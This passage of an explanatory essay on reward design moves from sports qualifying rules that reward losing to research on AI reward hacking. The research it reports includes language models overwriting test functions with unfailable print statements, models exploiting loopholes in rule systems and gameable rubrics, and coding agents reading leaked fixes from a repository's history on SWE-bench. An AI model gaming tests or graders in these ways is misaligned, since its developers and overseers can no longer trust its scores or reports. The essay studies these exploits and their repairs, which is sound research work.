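| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Teams advancing | | A and B | A and C |

If B wins, C takes first place in League 2 and B does not advance. If B loses, A wins both leagues but needs only one place, so B advances as runner-up in League 1.

Dagaev and Sonin proved that the flaw extends beyond this example. It requires at least two leagues with the same teams, at least one place on offer in each, at least four teams, and more teams than places. Under these conditions, for any ranking that rewards wins and any rule for passing on spare places, there is some set of results where a team is better off losing.

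Qualifying rules that combine one league and one knockout cup can be impossible to game, but only if the place left spare when the cup winner also qualifies through the league always goes to the next team in the league. The league then sends the same number of other clubs wherever the cup winner finishes, so no club can gain by helping the cup winner finish higher.

These theorems prove that a bad set of results is possible, but not that it is likely. Dagaev and Sonin's model also records each match only as a win, a draw or a defeat. Barbados had a reason to score an own goal because of the margin of victory and a goal that counted twice. The model includes neither, so an organiser who checked the Caribbean rules against it would have found nothing wrong.

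Margins mattered again at the 2014 European handball championship. The top three teams in each group of four advanced, and each kept only the points it had won against the other two, as in cricket's Super Six. Poland had lost to Serbia by a goal and played Russia last. If France then beat Serbia, a Polish win by one or two goals would eliminate Serbia, and Poland would keep the two points from beating Russia. A win by four or more would eliminate Russia, and Poland would keep none. Poland led 23–18 with eight minutes left and won 24–22, and Serbia went out. Teams often lose part of a lead, so the score is weak evidence that Poland eased off.

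Csató proposes that teams carry forward half of all their points from the first stage, including those won against eliminated teams. A team's total then doesn't depend on which rivals advance. His simulations suggest that organisers could have removed the incentive this way and the better teams would still have done about as well as under the old format.

### UEFA's entry and seeding rules

UEFA's club competitions have repeatedly had the flaw that Dagaev and Sonin described. The leading clubs in each national league enter the Champions League, Europe's richest club competition, and the next few enter the second-tier Europa League. The national cup winner also received a Europa League place. Until 2015, if the cup winner qualified for the Champions League through its league position, its Europa League place usually went to the losing cup finalist.

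The Dutch club Heerenveen faced the consequences on 6 May 2012, when it played Feyenoord in the last round of the league. PSV Eindhoven had already won the cup. Csató (2019), in *When UEFA rules had inspired unfair behavior on the field*, works through the possible results. The important ones are those in which PSV and AZ Alkmaar both won, as they did:

| Club | Points before | If Heerenveen drew | If Heerenveen lost |
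|---|---|---|---|
| Feyenoord | 67 | 68 (third) | 70 (second) |
| PSV | 66 | 69 (second) | 69 (third) |
| Heerenveen | 64 | 65 (fifth) | 64 (fifth) |
| AZ | 62 | 65 (fourth) | 65 (fourth) |

Heerenveen would finish fifth either way. After a draw, PSV would enter the Champions League, the losing cup finalist would take PSV's Europa League place, and Heerenveen would have to enter a play-off against three other Dutch clubs. After a defeat, PSV would stay in the Europa League and Heerenveen would qualify directly.

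Heerenveen lost 3–2. A late equaliser would have harmed the team and sent PSV to the better competition, and Csató thinks Heerenveen would probably have tried harder to score without this incentive. But a win would also have secured Heerenveen a European place, and the betting odds showed no sign that bettors expected a deliberate defeat.

Dagaev and Sonin published their analysis in March 2013. That September, UEFA announced that from 2015 the losing finalist would never inherit a place (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013, *World Cup football and game theory*).

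A similar flaw appeared in the Champions League in the season the repair took effect. From 2015–16 to 2017–18, the Europa League holder was guaranteed a place in the Champions League play-offs. It went straight to the group stage if the Champions League holder also qualified through its domestic league, which left a place free. A Europa League holder therefore had reason to help a Champions League holder from the same country finish high enough in their league to qualify.

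*UEFA Champions League entry has not satisfied strategyproofness in three seasons* (Csató, 2019) gives an example in which Manchester United would have been better off losing a match than winning it. In 2016–17, the top three teams in England went straight to the Champions League group stage. Manchester City finished third with 78 points, two ahead of Liverpool, and United won the Europa League. If City had also won the Champions League, they would have qualified twice, and United would have taken the spare group-stage place. But if United had beaten City in September 2016 instead of losing 2–1, City would have had 75 points and finished below Liverpool. City would then have needed the place reserved for the Champions League winner, leaving United with only the play-offs.

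None of this happened, because City went out in the last 16, and United could hardly have planned it in September. In two of the three seasons both holders were Spanish, but Barcelona and Real Madrid finished too high for the rule to matter. From 2018–19 UEFA guaranteed the Europa League holder a group-stage place, which removed the incentive. Csató had suggested giving the spare place to the next club in the national league. That would have sent Valencia, Villarreal and Liverpool straight to the group stage in the three seasons, so the choice of repair mattered to clubs that had no part in the problem.

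In *Misaligned incentives in sports*, Csató and Ilyin (2025) write that the rules from 2024 removed one opportunity for manipulation but created another. The seeding for the Champions League draw had also been open to manipulation since 2015–16 because of how UEFA filled vacant places. Under the new rules, each club except the Champions League holder is seeded on its own coefficient, a score for past results in Europe. Csató and Ilyin regard this seeding rule as incentive compatible.

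Csató's 2022 seeding paper gives reason to doubt that the new seeding is completely safe. A club that has already qualified gets a better seeding if the other qualifiers have lower coefficients than its own. In one example, with several real results changed, Leicester (coefficient 22.0) is sure of a Europa League place, while Wolverhampton (18.1) and Tottenham (85.0) compete for another. Leicester can keep Tottenham out by losing to Wolverhampton, which moves Leicester from the third group of seeds to the second. Csató would instead give each qualified club the highest coefficient of any club that finished below it. Leicester finishes above Tottenham whether or not it loses, so it would gain nothing by losing.

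The new gap comes from an extra Champions League place for each of the two countries whose clubs did best in Europe the season before. The gap depends on UEFA filling any place left free by a trophy holder before it awards this extra place. Csató and Ilyin take the German league table before the last round of 2023–24 and change one earlier result, so that Leipzig has 64 points and Dortmund 63. Frankfurt is certain to finish sixth and has to play Leipzig. Dortmund is in the Champions League final.

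- If Dortmund finishes fifth and wins the final, it enters as holder, and the extra German place goes to Frankfurt.
- If Dortmund finishes fourth and wins the final, its spare place goes to the Ukrainian champions, and fifth-placed Leipzig takes the extra German place.
- If Dortmund loses the final, Frankfurt misses out wherever Dortmund finishes.

Frankfurt should therefore lose to Leipzig to keep Dortmund fifth. In reality, Dortmund was already certain to finish fifth, so Frankfurt did not have this incentive.

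Csató and Ilyin offer two repairs. UEFA could award the extra places first, which would solve Frankfurt's problem but leave an eliminated club with a remote incentive to help an opponent win the Champions League. It could instead give a holder's spare place to the next club in the holder's own league. This would close the loophole completely, partly because clubs from the same country cannot meet in the league phase, but it would give more places to countries that already have many.

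Organisers who keep a flawed format can still make it rarer for a team to gain by losing. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* examines the European qualifiers for the 2022 World Cup, which reserved two play-off places for group winners from another competition, the Nations League. Hungary ranked ahead of Albania for these places, and the two teams were in the same qualifying group. Albania could improve its chances by losing to Hungary twice, since Hungary might then qualify without needing one of the reserved places. Simulations showed that keeping certain teams apart in the draw would make such situations much less likely.

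### When a proxy reward is safe to maximise

An incentive-compatible rule ensures that competitors never gain by doing worse, but they can still raise their scores in ways the rule-makers did not want. Alina Zagitova could not have gained from a lower score, yet the way she raised hers defeated the purpose of skating's late-jump bonus. Training pushes an AI system towards a higher reward, so it is important that a higher reward means better behaviour.

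*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares two reward functions. The true reward captures what the designers want, and the proxy is what they use in training. A policy's score under each function is the average total reward it would earn. The pair is *hackable* if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy score and lower the true score. Otherwise, the pair is *unhackable*. A switch that changes only one of the two scores does not make the pair hackable.

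One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point of true reward. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Designers can leave things out of a proxy as long as everything they omit is worth no more in total than any single thing they include.

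This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Compare two policies under the proxy that pays for the attic and bedroom:

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen, every day | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms with probability 1/6, otherwise nothing | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The proxy now favours a robot that is usually idle over one that cleans a room every day.

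The same trick works against almost any proxy. Suppose one policy is best under both the true reward and the proxy reward, and another is worst under both. A mixture can use the best policy with some probability and the worst otherwise. For any third policy, one probability makes the mixture match its true reward, and one makes it match its proxy reward. If these probabilities differ, a mixture with a probability between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable unless the two probabilities are equal for every policy, which would mean that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

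Over all policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank them exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score, which makes it useless for training. Skalse and colleagues prove that this also holds for policies that choose afresh at each step and cannot commit to one random choice at the start. The result still holds when we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. Language models normally sample their words at random, so this strict result is the relevant one for them.

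The condition is looser over a limited list of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed choices of rooms. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a copy of the true reward's ranking. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking. The proxy is unhackable because a tie does not count as a reversal.

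But the guarantee covers only the policies on the list. Suppose the robot gains a ninth option, sweeping the attic's dirt into the kitchen. That option earns a point under the proxy and achieves nothing of value, whereas cleaning only the kitchen earns no proxy reward but does some good. Adding it to the original eight policies therefore makes the proxy hackable.

The definition is also stricter than a developer needs in practice, because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never reach the policies that make it so. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward ignores such behaviour. They advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before anyone uses it.

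A later standard for avoiding reward hacking is easier to meet. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on a reasonable proxy has a lower true reward than the policy the developers started from. A proxy can meet this standard even if it ranks many policies wrongly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repair method meets the standard.

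### Whether repeated repair settles down

A rule-maker who cannot create a perfect measure might hope to approach a good one through repeated repairs. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of this process. A bank uses a formula to predict which loan applicants will default. Applicants respond by changing whatever they can, such as their number of credit lines. The bank fits a new formula to the new data, applicants respond again, and so on.

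Whether retraining settles depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the formula. The other two describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that the bank tries to minimise. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the formula change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable formula from any starting point, because each round multiplies the distance between any two formulas by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one. If ε is larger, retraining can fail to converge.

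A one-number example shows both outcomes. Suppose a school sets each year's pass mark at the previous year's average score. Pupils would average 10 with a pass mark of zero, and each extra point on the mark changes the average by e points, so the new mark is 10 plus e times the old one. For a squared-error loss, β equals γ and ε is the absolute value of e, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1.

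| Round | Mark if e = 0.5 | Mark if e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 259.6 |

With e = 0.5, the mark settles at 20, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20. With e = 1.2, each increase is 20% larger than the one before, so the mark grows without limit.

A rule-maker can also overcorrect. If e is −1.2, the mark swings up and down by growing amounts. This is a little like the 1992 repair of cricket's rain rules, which reversed their bias. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges in a broader class of problems when it uses past data sets as well as the newest one. In the school example with e = −1.2, averaging the last two years' scores makes the mark settle at about 4.5, but the mark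 still does not settle if e is 1.2.

Making exploits harder can help too. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulated loan market, ε is smaller when it is harder for applicants to alter their details. A bank that cannot prevent manipulation may still be able to make it difficult enough that retraining settles.

A stable rule is not necessarily a good one. The school's mark of 20 is stable because it matches the average score that it produces. But if the pupils gained their extra ten points by practising test technique, the mark is stable even though they have not become better pupils.

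A stable rule may not be the best one, even when accurate prediction is the only aim. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one set of numbers, the stable prediction has an average squared error of 0.188, while a more extreme prediction has an error of 0.183 because it makes the coin more predictable. Retraining never finds the more extreme prediction, since each round treats the latest data as fixed. The gap between the stable and best rules is at most proportional to ε, which measures how strongly people respond to the rule, so the gap is small when they barely respond.

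The model's most important assumption is that the same rule always produces the same response. This did not hold in Australian football, where defenders got better at disguising deliberate rushed behinds while the penalty stayed the same. In the school example, if pupils discovered a trick that raised e from 0.5 to 1.2 after the mark had settled at 20, the next three marks would be 34, 50.8 and 71. The school could not have predicted this rise from the years of stable marks.

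## Experiments that repair the reward an AI is trained on

The school in the previous section could not have known that its pupils were about to discover a new trick. Researchers who train an AI system have a better chance of spotting one early, because they can record every attempt the system makes.

### How soon an exploit appears, in training steps

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode programming problems. At each training step, a model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. Wu and Tang also let the models overwrite the function that runs the tests. No prompt suggested this, but no rule forbade it, so it was an exploit rather than a breach.

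Both models went through the same three phases, and did so in all five runs with different random seeds:

1. **Steps 0 to 10.** Many answers replaced the tests from the very first step. But the replacements were real tests, and the model's own code failed them.
2. **Steps 10 to 25.** The models largely stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded, because the problems were of medium or high difficulty.
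3. **From about step 25.** The models went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that could not fail. This exploit dominated the rest of the 200-step run.

The model therefore started attempting an exploit immediately, and a working version became dominant after about 25 steps, or 6,400 answers. A check at step 20 would have suggested that the model had given up cheating.

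The models returned to the exploit because solving problems honestly brought so little reward. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still went back to it. Wu and Tang then limited the number of correct answers that could influence each training step, lowering the limit from 50 of the 256 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner the exploit took over. Lyu and colleagues had likewise found that exploits took hold on hard problems and never on easy ones.

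Two of the repairs Wu and Tang tried still let the model rewrite the tests, but penalised answers that seemed to take advantage of this. In one, a separate AI model judged whether an answer had exploited the grader. The other relied on the internal activity of the model being trained. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, and found a pattern of activity that distinguished the two kinds. Training then reduced the reward for any answer that showed more of this pattern than its group's average. At the strength they chose, the penalty could turn a reward of 3.5 points negative.

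| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: exploit rate | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: exploit rate | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests open to rewriting, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty based on internal activity | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests closed to rewriting | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

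(Wu and Tang measured the exploit rate after training, with the tests open to rewriting, and the share of problems solved with the tests closed.)

Closing the tests worked best on all four figures. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting a model's permissions is usually simpler than their method, and say they left the tests open to study the exploit. Their penalties are more useful when a developer cannot close the gap, but the experiment covers only one kind of exploit.

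A lenient grader can harm training even when nobody can tamper with it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened graders, on tasks where a program could also score every answer exactly. In every replication, the model trained on one lenient grader earned less true reward than a control model trained on the exact scores, and in most the difference was significant. A second lenient grader did more harm.

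### Repairs written as new prohibitions

Most rules cannot be made as secure as a locked file. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone repairs a set of written rules one loophole at a time. They built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of these, they took real regulations, on subjects such as insider share dealing and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those loopholes to fictional worlds.

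Each round of the experiment goes as follows:

1. The model reads the rules, the scoring system and any repairs so far, and writes a group of plans in ordinary language.
2. A second AI model translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and scores the result.
3. A plan that violates a repair earns nothing. Other plans earn more the higher they rank in their group, plus a bonus for beating the best earlier score.
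4. Training makes plans like the better-rewarded ones more likely.
5. For each successful exploit, an AI model writes a new rule to prohibit it, which the trained model reads in the next round.

The model is never instructed to look for loopholes. Even so, after ten rounds its plans matched an average of 61% of the real amendments, meaning they used a loophole that each of those amendments had closed. In the airline system, one plan matched nine of the ten amendments. The plan was to buy a cheap ticket to a more distant city and leave at the stopover, carry only hand luggage because checked bags go on to the final stop, and keep frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings.

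Much of that 61% probably reflects what the model already knew, since people have written about these loopholes for years. Liu and colleagues sampled the same number of plans from the untrained model in a single pass, and those plans matched 54% of the amendments, so training added about seven percentage points. On the fictional rule systems, the untrained model did better than the trained one, 61% to 52%. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model pursuing a score will use loopholes than that it needs training to find them.

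Harsher penalties did little to stop this. The scoring systems deduct points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points for a suspended social media account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20 and left the gains unchanged. Larger deductions delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of amendments matched stayed roughly level, even at 20 times the original penalty. This is probably because the deductions apply to being caught or to failed plans, and a good loophole avoids both. Increasing the punishment for a handball on the goal line is different, because the referee sends off the same player who benefits.

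Liu and colleagues also extended training to 100 rounds on five of the historical rule systems:

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Repairs added | Round with the best score | Real amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

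None of the systems reached a new best score after round 50, but the model kept finding loopholes through all 100 rounds. Liu and colleagues conclude that exploits and repairs never settle down. In their figures, though, later loopholes generally scored less than earlier ones, so the repairs may have been reducing what an exploit could gain. In the last round, the pass rate was zero in four of the five systems, which suggests that hardly any plan could still satisfy all the accumulated repairs.

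They attribute the continuing loopholes to the many repairs that addressed the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. The model then complied with the new wording and did much the same thing in other terms. The drug-patent system shows how this can happen. In the United States, a lawsuit by the maker of a brand-name drug can delay approval of a generic copy for 30 months. The model's first repair stopped companies from obtaining several such delays for the same generic, as Congress did in 2003. The next repairs limited payments to generic makers for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later ones restricted moving patients to a slightly altered version of the drug, which Congress has debated but not prohibited. Each repair closes one way of delaying competition, but delay remains just as profitable, so there is always a reason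 to look for another.

This explanation is plausible and fits the sporting record, in which the repairs competitors tended to exploit were those that left the reward in place. But the experiment does not test it directly, because every repair added a prohibition and none changed how outcomes were scored. There were therefore no rule systems with repaired mechanisms for comparison. In addition, an AI model wrote the repairs, and a skilled legislator might have written better ones.

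### Repairs that change what earns points

A different kind of repair changes the scoring itself. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to medical questions with no single right answer. Developers often grade answers to such questions with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. When an AI model writes the rubric, the criteria tend to be loose. For example, an answer can satisfy "mentions the risk of bleeding" without saying anything useful about bleeding.

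Dai and colleagues therefore attack each rubric before using it for training. An AI model that can see the rubric writes the most useless answer it can that still scores as highly as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20 out of 1, the model rewrites the question and the rubric. A new attack then tests the rewrite, which replaces the original only if the useless answer scores lower relative to the honest one than before. After at most two such rounds, the question enters training, even if the attack can still succeed.

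Repairs continue during training. Whenever the rubric gives its highest score to an answer that is worse according to a separate comparison, the model proposes new criteria and keeps only those that favour the better answer. The attacker then tries again. After the first repair, it found a new exploit in 84% of cases (247 of 293). Yet the system trained with repeated repair scored higher on an outside test than one trained without the attacker.

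In one case from the training log, the question was about collarbone injuries in adolescents, and the original rubric offered 19 points. A useless answer earned all 19, while an honest one earned about nine, a score of 0.47. The repair added a six-point criterion for stating how often one type of dislocation presses on structures in the chest, which only the honest answer did.

| | Useless answer | Honest answer | Useless answer's lead |
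|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 19/19 = 1.00 | 9/19 = 0.47 | 0.53 |
| After the repair | 19/25 = 0.76 | 15/25 = 0.60 | 0.16 |

The useless answer still wins, so this repair would be a failure if judged only by the number of successful attacks. But the useless answer's lead has shrunk by more than two-thirds, and it can no longer get full marks, because a model in training now has to supply the fact to earn the last six points. Across the rewrites made before training, the rubrics could still be exploited, but for much less reward. The useless answer's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01, and the honest answer came out ahead on 33% of the repaired questions, up from 0.1%.

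The outside test was HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks whose rubrics physicians wrote and which played no part in training:

| Version of the 9-billion-parameter model | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.329 |
| Trained on model-written tasks and rubrics, without repair | 0.424 |
| Also revising the instructions for writing tasks and rubrics during training | 0.506 |
| Also attacking and repairing the rubrics | 0.533 |

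Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from revising the instructions, and the attacks added 2.7 points. With only 525 tasks, some of that gain could be chance. AI models also graded the test, so the grading may share some weaknesses with the training rubrics, though a different AI judge ranked the systems in the same order.

Dai and colleagues told the repairing model not to rely on prohibitions, warning that banning the exploiter's sentence "only taxes the shortcut" because the criteria that rewarded it are still there. About four-fifths of the criteria the system added during this training run awarded points for substance, and the rest deducted points for errors. This may help explain why their repairs reduced the value of exploits so quickly, although their tasks are too different from Liu and colleagues' rule systems for a direct comparison. Prohibitions are still useful,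 because in a third of the 12,147 exploits that Dai and colleagues classified, the answer contained wrong or unsafe material that no criterion penalised.

A reward is hardest to repair when nobody has written down its rules. Developers often train a model on scores from a second network that has learned to imitate human preferences, and that network may reward irrelevant features such as length. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a model's answers before and after training, fit a new reward that explains the change, and break this reward down into separate features. They treat a feature as suspect if it raises the scores of known exploits far more than those of ordinary answers. They then train the model further with a reward that ignores or penalises the suspect features.

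Suspect features identified exploits with precision above 90%, and the repaired models kept their abilities to within 3% of the originals. But the method needs examples of an exploit before it can find the cause, so it is better suited to repairing known exploits than to discovering new ones. Beigi and colleagues tested it on familiar problems such as long-winded answers and excessive refusals.

### Learning a correction from comparisons

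People can often recognise bad behaviour without being able to say which part of the reward encouraged it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses such judgements to repair a reward that a designer wrote by hand. The method also needs a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates human drivers, which may be mediocre. It then repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
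2. Record attempts by this policy and by the reference policy.
3. Show a person pairs of attempts, one from each policy, and ask which is better.
4. Fit a correction to the original reward so that the corrected reward agrees with all the preferences collected so far.
5. Return to step 1 with the corrected reward.

Step 4 has many possible solutions. If the person prefers attempt A but the original reward favours B, the correction could raise the reward for A or lower it for B. The method tends to lower it for B, on the assumption that most exploited rewards are too high for some unforeseen behaviour. It also tries not to change the reward where it already matches the person's preferences. Both tendencies weaken over successive rounds, so the method can eventually correct other kinds of error.

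One test used a simple simulated garden in which the system is supposed to water tomatoes. The original reward depends on how watered the tomatoes look, and they all look watered when the system steps onto a sprinkler square. The rest of the reward is sensible, so correcting it in a few situations could be enough.

The method guarantees that if the policy is the same in two successive rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. Roughly, if people still preferred the reference policy's attempts, the corrected reward would have to rank those attempts higher, and the trained policy would have changed because it maximises that reward.

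The proof assumes that people compare every pair of attempts, make no mistakes, and judge each attempt by how far it falls short of the best possible choices. It also assumes that training finds the best policy for each reward. It does not show that the policy will ever stop changing. And if the reference policy is poor, a policy that does at least as well may still be poor.

In experiments on the garden, a motorway, insulin treatment for diabetes and pandemic restrictions, the method did better than its guarantee alone would suggest. The original reward on the motorway was average speed, and the automated cars learned to block an on-ramp so that slower traffic could not join. After two repairs, the method was well ahead of every alternative in three of the four settings, including methods that learned a whole new reward from preferences, and it tied with the best alternative on the motorway.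 It also outperformed the reference policy in all four.

A simulation generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors, so no people took part. Each result averages only three runs. In the insulin setting, the patient's results eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward continued for longer than it had during the repairs.

### Why every new test needs a correct answer

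A repair can close an exploit and still make the reward worse. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines programming tasks in which a model earns reward by passing software tests. If the tests accept a wrong solution, the obvious repair is to add a test that rejects it, and developers increasingly ask AI models to write that test.

Rajan had an AI model write such tests for faulty tasks and ran them on a solution known to be correct. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) rejected the correct solution. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the documented behavior.

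Asking another AI model to check the new tests did not solve the problem. Rajan collected the cases in which an AI judge had declared that a test blocked an exploit, then ran the tests. In 61 cases the outcome was clear:

| Result on the correct solution | Result on the exploit | Cases | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 31 | Closes the exploit |
| Fails | Not relevant | 14 | Denies honest work its reward |
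| Passes | Passes | 16 | Changes nothing |

Tests that reject correct solutions are probably the most harmful because they make reward harder to earn honestly. Wu and Tang's models went back to rewriting the tests because honest reward was scarce. Running each new test on a correct solution removes this error, but the test must also be run on the exploit to make sure it rejects it. In the run without the first check, the judge rated seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

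Reported exploits need the same check. The first version of Rajan's paper counted 14 of 49 tasks as exploitable, but on three of them the attacking model had written the correct solution. That version also reported nine of 11 tasks repaired, based on an AI judge. Rajan later corrected both figures.

The sample for these repairs contains only eight exploitable tasks. A later version of the work examined 324 wrong solutions that had passed their tests and become training examples for a coding model. For 290 of them, it produced a new test that accepts the correct solution and rejects the wrong one. AI models judged which solutions were wrong, so the total of 324 is less certain than the test results.

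### One developer's practice

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company dealt with exploits while training a large model. Over four weeks of reinforcement learning, the model made more than 100 million attempts, or about 41 a second. At that rate, it would produce the 6,400 answers that preceded the takeover in Wu and Tang's experiment in less than three minutes.

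Reflection usually removed exploitable tasks instead of repairing them. The company began with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. For tasks that require typing commands into a computer, it built an AI agent that tried to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution, and it discarded every task on which the agent succeeded. When a new exploit appeared during training, the company removed the affected tasks.

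The remaining tasks went through checks similar to those Rajan recommends. For the command-line tasks, a reference solution had to earn full reward in all five attempts, and a program that did nothing had to earn no reward in five attempts. Reflection also discarded tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed to solve. It did so for practical reasons, including that some tasks were broken, but this should also reduce the incentive to cheat that Wu and Tang found when honest reward was scarce.

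Other measures protected the grader. Reflection originally ran some graders in the same environment as the model's work, but moved them to a separate one after finding this setup vulnerable to exploits. For software tasks, it deleted later versions of the code, where the model might have found the answer. For web searches, it gave no reward to answers above a certain length unless they matched the reference exactly, because long answers could hedge between several possibilities.

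For software tasks, an AI judge also examined solutions that passed the tests, and it cut the reward to zero if it found a successful exploit. However, penalising cheating that a judge detects can make the remaining cheating harder to see. Reflection also looked for suspicious patterns across groups of attempts, such as different grades for nearly identical solutions. These patterns could reveal a faulty grader even when the judge had flagged nothing.

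The report does not compare training with and without these measures, so it is hard to say which ones mattered most. Deleting exploitable tasks is also easier for a company with millions of tasks than for one that has to train on a few thousand written by experts.

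## What happened when public AI benchmarks were repaired

Reflection could drop a faulty task whenever it found one, because only its own model was training on it. The maintainers of a public benchmark have less freedom, because developers quote its scores when they release models, and any change to the tasks or the grader makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. One example is SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks whose maintainers, users and critics have published much of what went wrong.

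### SWE-bench, 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench appeared in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a problem that the project's programmers had already solved on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The AI system receives the original problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The grader then runs hidden tests. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. Others passed both times and show whether the AI system's change broke anything else.

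The first revision was meant to fix unfair tests rather than exploits. Some hidden tests rejected correct work, for example because they required the exact wording of a warning that the report never mentioned. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to exclude it. This removed 68.3% of the screened tasks. In August 2024, 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified.

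OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the old one. The new set contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing unfair tasks probably accounted for part of the gain.

In September 2025, users reported that AI agents were finding the answers in the projects' stored history. Each task's copy of the project was supposed to end at the date of the problem, but some copies contained later changes, including the fix. Members of the SWE-bench team said that their code for removing later changes had missed some, and that only recent models seemed to take advantage of this. They removed the later history and did more cleanup in early 2026.

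That November, SWE-bench (2025) checked how often submissions to its leaderboard contained the original fix word for word. On Verified, the average was 6.7% and the highest was 13%, apart from one outlier at 78.7%. The outlier was a submission with the wrong file attached, and its rate on the 500 tasks that counted was 3.2%. These figures suggest there was little wholesale copying, but the check cannot detect a model that finds the fix and rewrites it, and a short fix can match by coincidence.

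OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers had reviewed each task. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required unstated details or checked for features the description did not mention. Second, models had seen some of the answers in training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce fixes or task descriptions in detail. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) had raised this concern two months earlier.

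Later scores make the second reason more convincing. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so a system that solved every task except those would score about 84%. *SWE-bench Verified*, an archived leaderboard from the evaluator Vals AI, shows a top score of 97% on 1 September 2026. That system failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed some unstated details from the style of the surrounding code, and the reviewers may have been too strict, but memory is a likely explanation for many of these passes.

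### SWE-bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a Scale AI benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. It had come out in September 2025, the month users reported the history leak in SWE-bench, and had the same leak.

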